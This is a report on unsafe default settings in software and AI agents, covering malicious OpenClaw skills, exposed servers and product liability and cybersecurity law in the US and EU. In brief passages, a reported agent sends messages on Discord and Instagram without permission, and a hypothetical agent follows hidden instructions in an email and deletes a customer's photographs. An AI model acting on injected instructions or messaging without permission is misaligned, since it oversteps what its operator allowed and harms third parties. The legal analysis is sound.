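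Well-documented losses are much harder to find than exposed servers. The largest known campaign against OpenClaw's users involved *skills*, add-ons that give the agent written instructions, and sometimes code, for a task. In early 2026, the security company Koi Security audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the project's marketplace, and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) notes that later reports raised the total to 1,184. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more, including two that steal data from Macs.

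The number of malicious skills doesn't measure how many people installed them. That number is also uncertain, because scanners rarely agree. Zheng and colleagues cite an analysis that used three scanners to check 67,453 submissions for malicious skills. Of the skills flagged as malicious, more than 80% were flagged by only one scanner, and 0.69% by all three.

A sandbox could have limited what a malicious skill's code could reach, and a prompt to approve commands might have alerted the owner. OpenClaw leaves both off by default. Neither would protect an owner who follows a skill's instructions to install a harmful program by hand. Checking an add-on before installation helps only until the add-on changes. Among 8,900 MCP servers with more than one published version, Kraishan found 370 that had moved to a different host under the same name, with no notice to people who had already installed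 them. Most of these moves were probably routine.

Operators can also suffer losses when their settings are sound. In early 2026, an attacker stole a maintainer's publishing credentials for Axios, a code library, and released a malicious version. Its installation script downloaded a program that gave the attacker remote control of Windows, Mac or Linux machines. Zheng and colleagues report that the attack reached OpenClaw installations and that a security company found the malicious code running on affected machines. OpenClaw's sandbox confines the agent's tools, so it would not have stopped code that ran during installation. Blocking installation scripts in the package manager would have stopped this attack, but some legitimate packages need them.

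The best-documented danger to third parties is the exposure of their personal data. One of the open MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues examined belonged to a customer management system that its owner had meant to keep internal. Anyone who connected could look up more than 5,000 records, with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. Requiring a login would have prevented this, but the customers had not chosen the software and could not have changed the setting. The researchers told the owner about the exposure, but it is unknown whether anyone had already copied the records.

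Some operators describe losses that no attacker caused, though nobody has verified their claims. One Reddit user in the study by Akhond and colleagues wrote that an agent got stuck overnight and used about two million tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) in six hours. A spending limit would have capped the bill. Another user said the agent had started sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Blocking its messaging tools would have prevented this.

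### Warnings from governments and employers

Techzine reports that Belgium's cybersecurity centre warned about OpenClaw's critical flaws soon after they became public. Zheng and colleagues note that six official bodies, including the US agencies CISA and NSA, later published joint guidance urging care with AI agents in general.

China has both restricted and encouraged the use of OpenClaw. Its national computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw posed serious security risks. CyberDesserts, citing Bloomberg, reports that on 11 March 2026 the authorities restricted state-run companies and government agencies from installing it on office devices. Banks told employees to declare existing copies for a security review, and the limits extended to personal phones connected to company networks. Meanwhile, local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were subsidising companies that built products on OpenClaw.

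There is little evidence that these restrictions changed behaviour. Twenty days later, about half of the 63,070 exposed copies were on the networks of the Chinese cloud companies Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Li and colleagues report that traffic from Chinese addresses grew more than fifteenfold in a month during a wave of enthusiasm that lasted until late March. But these figures mostly cover developers and start-ups renting cloud servers, not bank employees with office computers, so they don't show that the restrictions failed.

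Employers who restrict OpenClaw also can't rely on network scans to check whether staff comply. CyberDesserts points out that scanning a company's own addresses won't find a copy on an employee's private cloud account, even if that copy holds work passwords. An employee can also hide a copy from scans by closing its port, which leaves the agent's permissions unchanged. A company could learn more by using software that lists the programs on each work computer and comparing the number of installations before and after a ban. No such comparison seems to be public.

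## Who is liable when a user's settings cause harm

Customers whose records are exposed on an open server, like those Zhou and colleagues found, could sue for their losses. The defendant could be the maintainer who chose the default, a company that repackaged the tool, or the operator who left the setting unchanged.

### What an "as is" clause covers

Because the MIT License disclaims all warranties, users can't argue that the authors promised them working software. It also excludes liability for claims based on a contract and claims in *tort*, the law of wrongs between people who may have no contract. The Apache License 2.0 and version 3 of the GNU General Public License have similar clauses, but these apply only as far as the law allows, and many countries don't let a business use its terms to escape liability for injuring a consumer.

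None of these clauses binds a third party, who never accepted the licence.

American manufacturers could once defend themselves against claims from strangers by arguing that they had no contract with them. This was Buick's main defence in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, after a man who had bought his car from a dealer was hurt when a wheel collapsed. New York's highest court rejected it. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, according to the headnote in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, but was still responsible for the finished car. A company that builds somebody else's open-source code into its product is in much the same position.

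### Negligence, defects and warnings

*Negligence* is causing damage by failing to take reasonable care towards someone to whom one owes a duty. Two other common claims concern the product itself. A course outline from NYU Law (2014) gives their definitions from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law that judges may follow or ignore. A product has a *design defect* if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. *Failure to warn* is defined similarly, with a reasonable warning or instruction instead of an alternative design.

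An unsafe default fits the definition of a design defect well, because the safer alternative often requires changing only one line of code. Anycubic sold printers with the overheating check disabled, although Marlin's code already included it. An owner whose printer caught fire could cite the check as a safer design, but would still have to prove that it would have prevented the fire.

A warning does not generally excuse the maker from liability. Under the Restatement, the maker must use a safer design where one is reasonable, and warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design" (quoted in *Remove Child Before Washing*, an article on product warnings). FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* describes a man who fitted a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim despite a prominent warning that showed a person thrown into the air. The tyre exploded and left him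 with brain damage. His lawyer argued that other manufacturers already used a safer design, and the Texas Supreme Court upheld the maker's liability.

The older Restatement let manufacturers assume that people would read and heed a warning. In Compliance Magazine quotes the legal scholar David Owen, who thinks that users who ignore a warning of an evident danger should ordinarily not recover damages. But Owen makes an exception where the maker had a simple way to design the danger out, so his rule would do little to protect a maintainer who could have removed the danger by changing one line.

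Before they helped write the newer Restatement, Twerski and Henderson called the law on warnings little more than an "empty shell" because lawyers could get failure-to-warn claims to a jury by assertion alone. An injured person can nearly always think of another warning that the manual should have contained.

The New York case *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999) comes closer to the question of settings. A reversing bus hit a woman in a bus company's yard. The manufacturer had offered a reversing alarm as an optional extra, but the company had declined it because neighbours complained about noise. The court ruled for the manufacturer. It reasoned that a buyer may be the right one to decide whether to have a safety feature if three conditions are met: the buyer knows the product well and knows the feature exists, the product is reasonably safe without the feature in some normal uses,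 and the buyer can weigh the risks of its own use.

An experienced administrator who leaves MongoDB's login off behind a firewall might meet those conditions, but a beginner who has never heard of OpenClaw's sandbox wouldn't. The decision therefore gives makers of opt-in protections a defence that is strongest for professional tools. However, the injured woman, like a clinic's patients, had no say in whether the protection was used.

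In the other case, *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a teenager lost his hand in a meat grinder after his employer had removed the guard. New York law generally doesn't hold a manufacturer responsible for a design defect when a customer substantially alters a safe product. The court held that the manufacturer could still have a duty to warn people about the danger of removing the guard. On that reasoning, a maker who ships a safe default is in a much better position than one who doesn't, but may still need to explain what happens when a user turns it off.

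All this assumes that software is a product, which American courts have not settled. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its conversations.

### Europe's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product whether people install it or use it over the internet. Manufacturers are liable for defects even without proof of carelessness, and no contract can exclude that liability towards the injured person.

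A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including some misuse, and a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The manufacturer remains liable if an attacker exploited the defect, but a court may reduce the compensation if the victim's own carelessness contributed to the harm. If the manufacturer can still send updates, it can be liable for defects that appear after the sale and for failing to fix security flaws.

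The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. A claimant suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system works.

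Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for certain losses. If a company supplied the tool commercially, the directive would apply to the harms in the other fields roughly as follows.

| What happens | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A printer sold without overheating protection burns down a home | Yes, if the missing protection was a defect and caused the fire |
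| Attackers delete a shop's order database | No, because the shop uses the data for its business |
| A clinic's patient records leak | No, though data protection law may help |
| An agent runs up a large bill overnight | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A printed gun breaks and injures the shooter | Yes, if the design file was defective |
| A printed gun works and injures somebody else | Probably not, because the file did what people would expect |

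The directive mostly doesn't cover the best-documented losses from unsafe settings, which are wiped databases and leaked records. It is more useful for physical products such as printers, but there are no good figures on harm from those.

Open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. Publishing code in a public repository doesn't count as commercial by itself, and the exemption normally covers non-profit organisations too. It ends when a developer charges for the software, or takes personal data in exchange and uses it for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. If a manufacturer builds exempt code into a product and sells it, the manufacturer is liable for defects in that code instead of the original developers. For example, Anycubic, rather than Marlin's volunteers, would be liable for defects in a new printer's firmware.

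It is less clear whether the exemption covers a free program that a business offers to attract customers. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, thinks a free tool on a company's website would probably not qualify, because the business context matters more than the price.

### Which countries are ready

The new rules cover products that reach the market on or after 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but a correction made the start date one day earlier. Older products stay under the 1985 directive unless someone substantially modifies them.

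Each member state has to put the directive into its own law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts and seven had taken first steps. The law firm knew of no progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany's parliament passed its law after that, on 8 October. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, calls it the country's first comprehensive revision of product liability since 1989. Austria's justice ministry sent parliament a draft in October, but Januschewsky found no government bill in parliament as of 4 December.

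If a country misses the deadline for adopting the directive, victims there generally can't enforce it against a private company until the country adopts it, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it where they can. National laws may differ even among countries that meet the deadline. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumptions about proof.

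### An agent deletes a customer's photographs

Suppose a photo shop with three employees installs an open-source AI agent. Unless the owner changes a setting, the agent runs commands without asking. A customer shares a folder of family pictures so that the shop can print an album. Then an email with hidden instructions arrives, and the agent follows them and deletes the folder. The customer had no other copy and pays a data recovery company €900 to rescue some of the pictures.

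**The volunteer maintainer** is the hardest to hold liable. *Danger Is My Business* (Ausness, 2014) quotes the Restatement's rule on defective products, an American rule that applies to people "engaged in the business" of selling or distributing them. That leaves the customer with a negligence claim against a volunteer. The licence wouldn't bar the claim, but the customer would have to persuade a court that someone who publishes free code owes a duty to the clients of everyone who installs it. American courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and may not treat deleted files as damaged property. However, a maintainer who has documented the default as intentional could hardly argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

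In Europe, the maintainer is exempt from the directive. The customer could still bring a fault-based claim under national law, but few volunteers could pay a large award.

**A company that sold the shop a hosted version** of the agent would count as the manufacturer under the European Union directive, even if volunteers had written nearly all the code. The deleted pictures count as damage because the customer used them privately, and the loss includes the recovery bill. The company couldn't avoid liability by citing its terms of service, a warning in the manual or the fact that a criminal wrote the email.

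The manufacturer also probably couldn't reduce what it owed the customer by blaming the shop for leaving the default unchanged. Under the directive, a third party's mistake doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, and the shop is a third party to the customer's claim. The manufacturer might recover some of the money from the shop under national law.

The result would be less certain if the company had shipped the agent with approval prompts on and the shop had turned them off. The customer would have to argue that the agent was defective because users could turn the prompts off so easily, and a court might well disagree.

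Under the directive, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand would be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent lost. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

**The photo shop** is the most obvious target because it accepted the pictures, chose the agent and gave it access to the folder. The customer could sue for negligence or breach of contract and point out that turning on approval prompts would have taken a few minutes. The shop might answer that it had followed the standard installation. That is a poor argument for a business that handles other people's files, though it would be reasonable for a beginner.

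The shop wouldn't usually count as a manufacturer, since it only used the software. It could become one if it substantially rewrote the agent and then used it in the business. Changing an ordinary setting probably wouldn't be enough, because under the directive the change must be one the original manufacturer had not foreseen, and a manufacturer that offers a setting presumably foresaw its use.

**The model provider** supplied the language model that followed the hidden instructions. The directive treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, and its preamble says that a company whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for resulting harm. The customer could argue that a model is defective if it follows instructions in a stranger's email. Prompt injection is well known, so the provider can't easily argue that nobody could have known about the problem. It has a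 better defence in arguing that the public isn't entitled to expect a model that resists every such attack, since none does, and that the agent's designers chose to let the model run commands unsupervised.

In the United States, it is unclear whether a model legally counts as a product. But a California law in force since January 2026 prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

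| Defendant | Likely position in the United States | Likely position under the EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer maintainer | A negligence claim is possible but weak | Exempt |
| Company selling a hosted version | Liable if careless, or if the court treats the software as a defective product | Liable if the agent is defective |
| Photo shop | Liable if careless or in breach of contract | Not covered, but liable under national law |
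| Model provider | Unsettled | Liable if the model itself is defective |

When a shop installs the free version itself, a harmed customer has nobody to claim against under the directive, except perhaps the model provider. The directive makes commercial users pay for defects in open-source code, but with self-hosted tools there is often no company between the volunteer who wrote the code and the operator who runs it, so that rule has nobody to apply to.

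### Whether liability changes what makers do

The threat of legal action could deter a maker, leading it to fix a hazard or drop the product. It could also lead the maker to release the same product for free in a form that is harder to regulate, which would relocate the hazard. A company's decision to stop selling a product is consistent with either outcome.

In 2016, Comma.ai, a small Californian company, planned to sell the Comma One, a $999 device that would add automated steering, braking and acceleration to certain cars. That October, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered the company to answer questions about the device or face fines of up to $21,000 a day. NHTSA wrote that saying the driver remained responsible wasn't enough, because some drivers would probably use the device beyond its intended purpose.

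The founder, George Hotz, cancelled the product at once, saying he would rather build technology than deal with regulators and lawyers. About a month later, the company published the driving software, openpilot, under the MIT License. It later went back to selling hardware, and owners install openpilot on it themselves. The software's notice says that openpilot is for research and is not a product, and that users are responsible for complying with the law.

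The inquiry stopped one sale, but drivers still got the software, so it seems to have redirected the release much more than deterred it. This doesn't mean the roads became more dangerous. In 2020, Consumer Reports ranked openpilot on Comma's hardware above large carmakers' driver-assistance systems, partly because it monitors whether the driver is paying attention. That was a test of performance, and nobody seems to have compared crash rates for the cancelled and published versions, which would be difficult because the cancelled version never went on sale. The case also involved a regulator's demand for information, not a lawsuit by an injured person.

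Lawsuits against sellers of gun kits had a clearer effect on the companies. In August 2022, Washington, D.C., won a judgment of about $4 million against Polymer80, then a leading seller. In May 2023, the company and its founders agreed to pay Los Angeles $5 million and to stop selling kits in California without serial numbers and background checks. Polymer80 closed in 2024.

The effect on crime is less clear. According to the ATF's national trafficking assessment, police requests to trace suspected homemade guns rose from more than 19,000 in 2021 to 25,785 in 2022 and 27,490 in 2023. Growth slowed from about a third in 2022 to 7% in 2023, while the cases against Polymer80 were succeeding.

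But the federal rule on kits also took effect in August 2022, and several states passed their own laws around that time. Police may recover a gun years after someone built it, so the 2023 figure includes kits from before the settlements. The counts also combine kit-built and printed guns. The lawsuits changed how a large seller did business, but these figures can't show whether fewer people were shot.

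Relocation is probably easier for software and design files than for kits, because someone who stops selling a product can still publish its files online but not its physical parts. Comma.ai needed only a month to publish its code.

### Sparing volunteers and charging companies

Most proposals on software liability would spare unpaid maintainers. The US government's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) said responsibility should fall on those best able to prevent harm, not on open-source developers whose components companies build into their products. This position is close to Calabresi's idea of the cheapest cost avoider, but it also reflects who earns money from the code.

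The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for open-source software, criticised the EU's plan to exempt only software outside "the course of a commercial activity" (FSFE, 2023). It wanted liability to depend on who deploys the software and profits from it, since many small projects take some money without being much of a business. A maintainer who sells a few hours of support may be no better able to pay for an accident than one who sells nothing.

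Under the final directive, a manufacturer that uses a small software company's code can agree not to pass the cost of a claim back to that company, but the injured person can still sue either one. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, uses a commercial test similar to the directive's, and non-binding EU guidance from July 2026 interprets it in a way that spares individual contributors and projects that make no money, according to Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*.

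Holding commercial users liable gives them a reason to check the defaults they inherit. A printer maker that expects to pay for fire damage will check whether overheating protection is on, and if it contributes improvements to the original project, other users benefit too. But the person who chose the default has no legal reason to change it. If most people get a tool directly from its maintainer, as with a self-hosted agent, fixes that companies make to their own copies won't protect them.

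Some scholars also defend people's freedom to choose a riskier product. Ausness includes personal autonomy and consumer choice among the interests that sometimes outweigh safety. This is a good argument against making a maintainer compensate an expert who knowingly turned off a protection, but it applies poorly to the photo shop's customer, who made no such choice.

### Bills on AI liability

The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 and formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*). In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law, and a leading centre-right member replied that Europe already had a full rulebook in the AI Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI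 liability rules*). The same article reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

The United States has no general federal law on AI liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules. A newer proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft in early December, with one Republican backer, and that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

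## Laws that require safe defaults

Liability rules apply only after someone has suffered a loss, but several governments also require products to have certain settings when they go on sale. Their lawmakers usually had the Mirai botnet in mind.

### How Mirai spread

In 2016, malware called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers. Each infected device contacted random internet addresses to find other devices that accepted remote logins, then tried about 60 factory username and password pairs on them. If one worked, the attackers installed Mirai on the new device, which began searching too.

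That October, attackers used Mirai to flood Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and many people could not reach Twitter or Netflix for hours. The owners of the infected cameras usually noticed nothing. Some could not have prevented the infection, because the manufacturer had built the password into the firmware and they could not change it on the settings page. Restarting a camera removed Mirai from its memory, but another infected device could soon log in again.

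A different password for each device would have defeated this method. Lowercase letters and digits can form about 2.8 trillion eight-character passwords. If a manufacturer picked one at random for each camera, 60 guesses would succeed on about one camera in 47 billion. But a password doesn't stop an attacker who exploits a bug, as many of Mirai's successors did.

### The password rules in California and the UK

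California's 2018 law requires "reasonable" security features in connected devices and describes two acceptable ways to handle logins from outside the local network. The UK's rules are more specific. They ban universal and easily guessable passwords and require businesses to publish two kinds of information, according to *Regulations*, a guide for businesses from the Office for Product Safety and Standards.

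| | California | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2020 | 29 April 2024 |
| Passwords | A unique one for each device, or the user must set a new one before first use | No universal or easily guessable factory passwords |
| Other duties | Security features that suit the device and its data | Publish how to report security problems and how long updates will last |
| Who must comply | Manufacturers | Manufacturers, importers and retailers |
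| Enforcement | State and local government lawyers; the law sets no fine of its own | Fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, plus up to £20,000 a day |

In the UK, a company that puts its own brand on somebody else's device counts as a manufacturer. This would include the companies that sold Wanhao's 3D printer under other names, if the printer could connect to a network. The rules don't cover most laptops and desktop computers, so they do little to protect someone who runs a database or an AI agent on one at home.

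The British rule governs the passwords a device has but doesn't require a device to have one. The EU's rules for connected radio devices, in force since 1 August 2025, come closer to requiring one. They oblige manufacturers to protect networks and personal data, and a device that follows the official technical standards is normally presumed to comply. The European Commission withheld that presumption from devices that let the user go without a password.

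### Whether manufacturers complied

*Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for the UK government's technology department (DSIT), surveyed manufacturers between November 2023 and April 2024, just before the British rules took effect. Of the 394 manufacturers identified, only 33 took part. The researchers also looked for public evidence of compliance at 70 companies.

| Requirement | Manufacturers that said all their products complied | What the check of public information found |
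|---|---|---|
| Passwords | 17 of 33 | 32 of 70 complied at least partly |
| Contact for security reports | 19 of 33 | 24 of 70 showed evidence of compliance |
| Minimum update period | 9 of 33 | No clear information for 34 of 70 |

Some companies refused to take part because they feared the consequences of admitting they didn't comply, so the survey probably overstates compliance across the industry. But about six of the 33 said the password rule wasn't relevant to them, so the compliance rate among affected companies was higher than 17 in 33. Most respondents expected to meet all three requirements by the deadline.

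Nobody seems to have repeated the survey since the rules took effect. It is also unclear how often the Office for Product Safety and Standards has used its powers. The regulator describes its approach as "pragmatic and proportionate", which could mean many private warnings or very little activity. DSIT found that 88% of brands sold products through online marketplaces and that companies entered and left the market quickly, which probably makes enforcement difficult.

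There is also no good evidence that either law has reduced infections. Old devices stay in use for years after a law changes, and botnets include devices from countries without such laws. Manufacturers may also use the same firmware everywhere. A British rule would then protect buyers in Brazil too, and comparing the two countries would not show the benefit. A cheaper first step would be to measure compliance by buying the most popular cameras each year and checking their passwords, though this would not measure harm.

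### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to most hardware and software that businesses supply in the EU and that can exchange data with a device or network. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must sell these products "with a secure by default configuration", according to the copy of the Act on cyberresilienceact.eu, an unofficial guide. Users must also be able to reset a product to its original state. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree to different terms for a tailor-made product.

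Manufacturers have to work out which default settings are appropriate by assessing the product's risks, because the Act doesn't list any. Sorena, a compliance company, relays examples from the Commission, such as leaving network connections off until the user needs them. A company that sold a database with early MongoDB's defaults would find them hard to defend. It also couldn't point to a safer edition of the same program in its defence, because versions with different configurations count as separate products, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance.

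The duty to report security problems has applied since 11 September 2026. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines for a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product:

1. Within 24 hours, it sends an early warning.
2. Within 72 hours, it sends general information and an initial assessment.
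3. Within 14 days of a fix becoming available, it sends a final report.

Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents and submit a final report within a month after the 72-hour notice. The reporting duty covers products already on the market (Jones Day, 2026).

Whether an attack through an unsafe setting triggers these reports may depend on who chose the setting. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw in the product that a threat can exploit. That could include an unsafe default, but a setting the operator chose is harder to describe as a weakness of the product. CVE, the catalogue of known vulnerabilities, makes a similar distinction.

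The Cyber Resilience Act's deadlines have not changed. EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, marks the Act as changed, but the current consolidated version has the same date as the original publication, which suggests a correction rather than new duties. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a wider package of changes to digital law. The Commission's July 2026 notice, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, mentions the package but keeps both deadlines.

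### Volunteers, stewards and manufacturers

The Act requires a safe default in an open-source project only if somebody supplies the project commercially. It also created a category, the *open-source software steward*, for organisations that support open-source software without selling it. A steward can't be an individual, and it must give sustained support to software intended for commercial use and keep the project viable.

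| | Must supply a safe default? | Must report exploited vulnerabilities? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual who publishes free software without commercial activity | No | No | None |
| Steward | No | Yes, to the extent that it helps develop the software | None |
| Manufacturer | Yes, from December 2027 | Yes | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Stewards must also have a written cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities, according to *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a guide by the Italian software company Noze.

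A manufacturer that builds an open-source component into a product has to check the component with due care, and the finished product must comply in full. The component's developers don't become responsible for the product, but the manufacturer has to tell them if it finds a vulnerability in the component.

Much of the detail comes from the Commission's non-binding guidance, which it published in draft in March 2026 and in final form on 27 July. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Orrick says the Commission adopted the guidance in July, but cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* says formal adoption had to wait for all the translations.

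### A hobby repository

A programmer who publishes a small database on a public code-sharing site, with login turned off by default and a link for donations, has no duties under the Act, however unsafe that default is. The Act excludes free software that nobody supplies commercially. Under the guidance, a donation link doesn't change this, even if the donations exceed the project's costs. The programmer can also sell training or support separately without taking on duties. People who contribute code to the database but don't control its releases have no duties either.

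If donations work like a price, the developer is supplying a product commercially and counts as its manufacturer. The European Commission's draft guidance gives the example of a developer who provides security updates only to donors. A developer who requires users to hand over personal data for advertising also counts as a manufacturer.

### A foundation-backed agent

Suppose a non-profit foundation publishes a free AI agent, as OpenClaw's foundation does, and companies build products on it. According to the draft guidance, a non-profit's software is not on the market in the Act's sense if the organisation spends all its earnings after costs on non-profit goals. The foundation would probably be a steward, because it supports the software and businesses use it.

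The Act therefore wouldn't require the foundation to turn on the agent's sandbox or command prompts by default, but the foundation would have to handle vulnerabilities properly and report exploited ones. A company that sold an installable version would have to meet the safe-default requirement. If customers only used the agent remotely through a browser, the company might fall outside the Act, because the guidance generally treats remote software as a service.

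It is unsettled whether an agent that runs commands without asking has a secure default. The European Commission has asked Europe's standards bodies for about 41 technical standards, and a manufacturer that follows a relevant one can presume that its product complies. As of 27 July, none of these standards had official status, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Until one does, sellers have to justify an agent's defaults through their own risk assessments. A default of running every command unsupervised outside a sandbox would be hard to justify, because hostile text can easily mislead a language model.

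It is also unclear how much a foundation must report if it supports a project without writing the code. The Eclipse Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, proposes scaling the duty to the kind of help a foundation gives, whether non-technical support, computer infrastructure or engineering. CPANSec, a security group for an archive of Perl software, objected that the draft guidance overlooked common arrangements like the archive's, where the archive helps projects systematically but individual maintainers publish them.

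Organisations also get conflicting advice about whether they can decline the role. FSFE (2026) told developers that "no one has to become a steward", but in the Commission's draft, an organisation that meets the definition has a steward's duties whether it wants them or not. FSFE's advice is safe for individuals, who can't be stewards, but risky for a foundation.

### A printer with modified firmware

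A company that changes Marlin's firmware and sells it in a printer under its own name is the manufacturer. The Act covers the printer if it can exchange data with a computer or network, and the company is responsible for both the firmware and the hardware. The company must choose safe settings for remote access, such as requiring a login to control the printer over Wi-Fi.

The Act less clearly requires the company to leave the overheating check on. It deals with cybersecurity, and a thermistor can slip out of its block without any attack. The company could argue that ordinary product safety law covers this danger, and the Product Liability Directive would determine who paid for a fire. But cybersecurity rules also require manufacturers to limit the effects of an attack on users' health and safety. If an intruder could turn on the heater remotely, the check would help protect against a fire,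 and a risk assessment that ignored the check would look incomplete.

A dealer who installs different firmware before reselling the printer can become a manufacturer too if the change is substantial, meaning that it affects compliance, alters the printer's intended purpose or creates risks that the original manufacturer hadn't considered. Noze lists adding a remote connection as an example. If the change doesn't affect the security of the whole printer, the dealer is responsible only for the modified part. Someone who replaces the firmware on a printer at home isn't supplying a product and has no duties.

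### The cost of compliance

Most manufacturers in the British survey found the security requirements straightforward, except the one on update periods. The cost came from working out which products the law covered and proving compliance. Of 31 manufacturers, 21 had paid or expected to pay for legal advice, and 16 had arranged or planned independent testing. They were most worried about stock already in warehouses, because the rules apply whenever a business makes a product available, even if it was made before the deadline. Some expected to scrap devices they couldn't update.

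The EU's main rules are less harsh on old stock because they apply when a manufacturer first supplies a product. The Commission says an older design doesn't need changing if a risk assessment shows its existing protections are good enough. The Act is more demanding in other ways, such as generally requiring manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities for at least five years. This will cost far more than changing a default, and buyers will pay some of that cost through higher prices.

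Volunteers may still end up with some of these duties indirectly. Inno3, a French consultancy, warned that manufacturers could use contracts to pass their duties back to community projects. A project can refuse to sign, and FSFE suggests that the manufacturer should then find an alternative or maintain its own copy of the software. Refusing is easier for a project with many commercial users than for one that depends on a single company's money.

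### Projects that might leave Europe

Hansteen (2026), in *What has (can) the EU Cyber Resilience Act done (do) for you?*, rejects some developers' prediction that the Act would end open-source software in Europe. The exemptions for individuals and the lack of fines for stewards support Hansteen's view, because they mean a maintainer who gives software away has little legal reason to leave.

Misunderstanding the law could still lead some maintainers to quit. The Open Source Security Foundation found that 66% of open-source practitioners were unaware of the Act and unprepared for it (Muncaster, 2026, *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*). Many of them probably have no duties under the Act, but someone who hears only about fines of €15 million may quit before checking. There seems to be no count of projects that have withdrawn.

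Withdrawal would also be hard to enforce. An open-source licence can't exclude Europeans, so a maintainer who blocked downloads from Europe couldn't stop others from distributing copies there. European users would then depend on those distributors, who might be slower to pass on security fixes.

### Safe defaults as an excuse for locks

None of these laws requires manufacturers to block third-party firmware, though a manufacturer could use any of them to justify doing so, as TP-Link did under the American router rules. California's law states that manufacturers have no duty to prevent owners from modifying a device's software. The Cyber Resilience Act requires protection against changes "not authorised by the user", which seems to leave owners free to make their own.

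A company that wants a whole-device lock for commercial reasons can now call it a security measure. The EU guidance would be more useful if it explained how to protect a device from strangers without locking out its owner.

### Users who restore the unsafe setting

The law determines the setting at the time of sale, but buyers can change it afterwards, just as some Jupyter and MongoDB users undid their new defaults. California and the UK also let buyers choose their own passwords, and some will choose weak ones such as "password".

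This objection is much weaker for the devices that Mirai infected, because most of their owners had not chosen to keep the factory password and few needed it.
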